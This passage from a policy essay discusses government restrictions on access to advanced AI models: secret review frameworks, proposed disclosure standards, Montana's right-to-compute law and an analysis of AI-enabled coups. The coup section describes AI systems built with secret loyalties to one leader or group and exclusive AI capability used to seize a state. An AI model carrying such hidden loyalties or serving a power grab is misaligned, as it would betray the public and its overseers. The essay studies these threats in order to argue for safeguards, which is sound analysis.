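Government involvement in principle brought more accountability, since officials answer to voters and Congress, but it also made the criteria more secret, and voters cannot hold officials to account for choices they never hear about. It also became harder to tell who was responsible. A hospital that asks why it did not get GPT-5.6 may hear from OpenAI that the government approved the partners, and from the White House that the companies decide. With Glasswing, the hospital at least knew that Anthropic had made the decision.

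The secrecy also affects competition between developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that has read it can prepare its next model for the review, while a start-up has to guess whether the review will apply to it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says that membership of the trusted-partner programme may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and that outsiders do not understand its rules. Companies that want membership but don't know how officials award it have good reason to flatter those officials.

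Both senators and outside organisations demanded publication. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) complains about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asks for the process and standards behind limits on access within 30 days, and would accept a classified annex. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right joined the demand, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), asks the president to release the framework and develop it openly.

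The classified annex is a sensible compromise, because a test that shows how to break into a power station should stay secret, but the rule for choosing which power companies get the model need not. The administration has since agreed to another form of outside scrutiny. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed an accord with the administration will hire external auditors by the end of December and have independent board committees meet by the end of January 2027. The auditors will monitor the models' safety, but this will not give refused applicants the reasons for their refusal.

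### Proposals for a shared standard

The Comcast employees' proposal borrows from the way security researchers report flaws. Researchers once published flaws without warning, companies sometimes denied them or treated the researchers as criminals, and users suffered. Over several decades the two sides settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the manufacturer first and gives it time to make a repair. Standards bodies wrote the routine down, and the researchers gained some legal protection. The proposal calls its equivalent for AI models "Responsible Advanced Access" and asks any scheme to answer five questions in public:

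1. Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
2. What must participants do in return, such as protecting the model and sharing what they learn?
3. In what order do organisations get access, and how does the group grow?
4. Who brings the parties together and coordinates them?
5. Who writes the rules on use, and what happens to those who break them?

Glasswing answers the first two questions in outline and the third only partly. It grew in stages, but Anthropic did not publish a schedule that a hospital could plan around. The White House framework may answer all five questions, but only the companies that have read it would know the answers.

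The questions cover participants' obligations in detail but omit how a rejected applicant can challenge the decision. This may be because Comcast wrote them, and a company that large is more likely to be admitted than refused. RUSI does ask how someone who is refused can challenge the result, as well as who draws up the tiers of access and whether the criteria are public.

RUSI wants shared benchmarks and processes across the industry. It points out that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, and that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received. A researcher who finds no flaw may then be unable to tell whether the model is safe or whether the developer had switched off the part she needed to test.

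A common standard could also protect developers from governments. At present each company negotiates alone, and one that has just had a dispute with the Pentagon is poorly placed to refuse a request. If every developer followed the same published rules, an official who wanted one of them to exclude a particular customer would have to ask for an exception that others could see. RUSI does not claim this would remove the pressure. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets the Commission demand access to models but sets out that power in a published law.

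None of these proposals sets a time limit, which matters a great deal during an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) concludes that qualified defenders need verified access, with every action logged, and emergency admission during a major incident. He would measure how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool.

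Ondrejka works for a military software company and acknowledges its commercial interest in the access rules. His measure is good nonetheless, because an office could satisfy all five questions and still take six weeks to answer its emails. He also concedes that an intruder might steal a defender's credentials, so emergency admission should go to organisations that have proved their identity beforehand.

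### A right to compute

These proposals govern how someone decides, while Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits what the state government may decide. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines computing resources to include software and machine learning as well as chips. It defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

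This is close to the strictest test that American courts use for constitutional rights, and much more demanding than their usual check for arbitrary decisions. The government has to prove its case, whereas ordinarily the challenger has to show that the government was unreasonable.

The law binds public authorities in Montana, but not the federal government or a company that chooses its own customers, so it could not have affected the launch of GPT-5.6. The launch still illustrates what the test would require if it applied to the federal government.

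Protecting power stations and banks from attack would easily count as a compelling interest. It is less clear that the restriction was necessary. OpenAI had reported that Sol could not complete a full attack in its browser tests, and the administration published no evidence that it could. The government might have had classified evidence, which a judge could examine in private, but a statement of concern alone would not establish necessity.

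The limits would have been hardest to defend as narrowly tailored, because they covered all three models in the series. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as comparable to GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. If Terra was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, withholding it protected nobody. The government would have needed to show that Terra was better, which is possible, since OpenAI reported that all three models hacked better with more time to reason. It would also have needed to explain why OpenAI's classifiers and account checks were not enough for the weaker models. In the government's favour, the limits were meant to last only weeks. A court applying Montana's test might have accepted a brief delay for Sol but not for Terra.

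The government made a request, and OpenAI agreed to it. If a request does not count as a restriction, officials can avoid even a very strict test by never issuing an order. American courts sometimes treat a request backed by a threat as coercion, and OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best models. But OpenAI would have had to claim coercion in court while hoping for the same officials' help with its next release.

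### When restriction concentrates power

Everything so far assumes that the people who decide will at worst be careless, biased or self-interested. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a worse possibility, that a few people with control over very advanced AI could use it to seize a state. Applied to restrictions on access, their argument goes roughly as follows:

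1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has needed many people to help, and enough of them have sometimes refused.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, including planning, hacking, persuasion and eventually fighting.
3. Restricting access leaves this AI with a few officials or company leaders, while those who might stop them go without.
4. A restriction meant to prevent misuse by outsiders can therefore make misuse by insiders more likely.

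"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others later rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Restrictions on access bear most directly on the third route, because they can create that exclusive access. This objection to restrictions applies to companies as well as governments, and it does not depend on anyone having bad intentions when the restriction begins.

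The second premise is about systems more capable than those of 2026, because a model that can break into a simulated research company cannot run an army. But the June order already shows how the third premise could come true. Under the order, the executive branch may have a covered model for up to 30 days before any outside partner does. The order mentions federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure as possible users of such models, but not Congress or the courts. This is a small step, because 30 days is a short time and the developer still has the model, but it would be a much larger one with a model that could get into almost any network. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports a less dramatic form of the same worry from John Coleman of the free speech organisation FIRE, who warned that a few would control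 a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has them alone, though they do not conclude that everyone should have every model. They also want rules on how governments and developers may use the systems, audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. Publishing the parameters would not replace these measures, since whoever owns the most chips could still run the most copies.

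The obvious reply is that each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Suppose each institution has a 1% chance of having it stolen each year, independently of the others. The yearly risk of at least one theft is 1% with one holder, about 5% with five, and about 87% with 200. For a model that could design a new disease, even 5% might be far too high.

This is a strong argument against admitting 200 holders but a much weaker one against admitting five. The first few holders probably provide most of the protection against a coup, because a single independent body with the same tools could discover what the others were doing, while every additional holder raises the risk of theft. The institutions also do not all need their own copies. A legislature's security team could use a model on the developer's servers, under a contract that prevented the executive from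 ordering the team's access cut off. A thief who stole the team's password would still not have the model's parameters. If a capability is too dangerous to share even this way, the same fear of misuse is a reason for the first holder not to keep it.

Sharing access to a model protects people only if the institutions that receive it can act independently. If the White House approved trusted partners one by one, they might include banks, software companies and telephone networks, but partners that wanted to stay on the list would be reluctant to report what the administration was doing with the model. A congressional office with its own experts, and access that the president could not revoke, would be a better check than any number of such partners.
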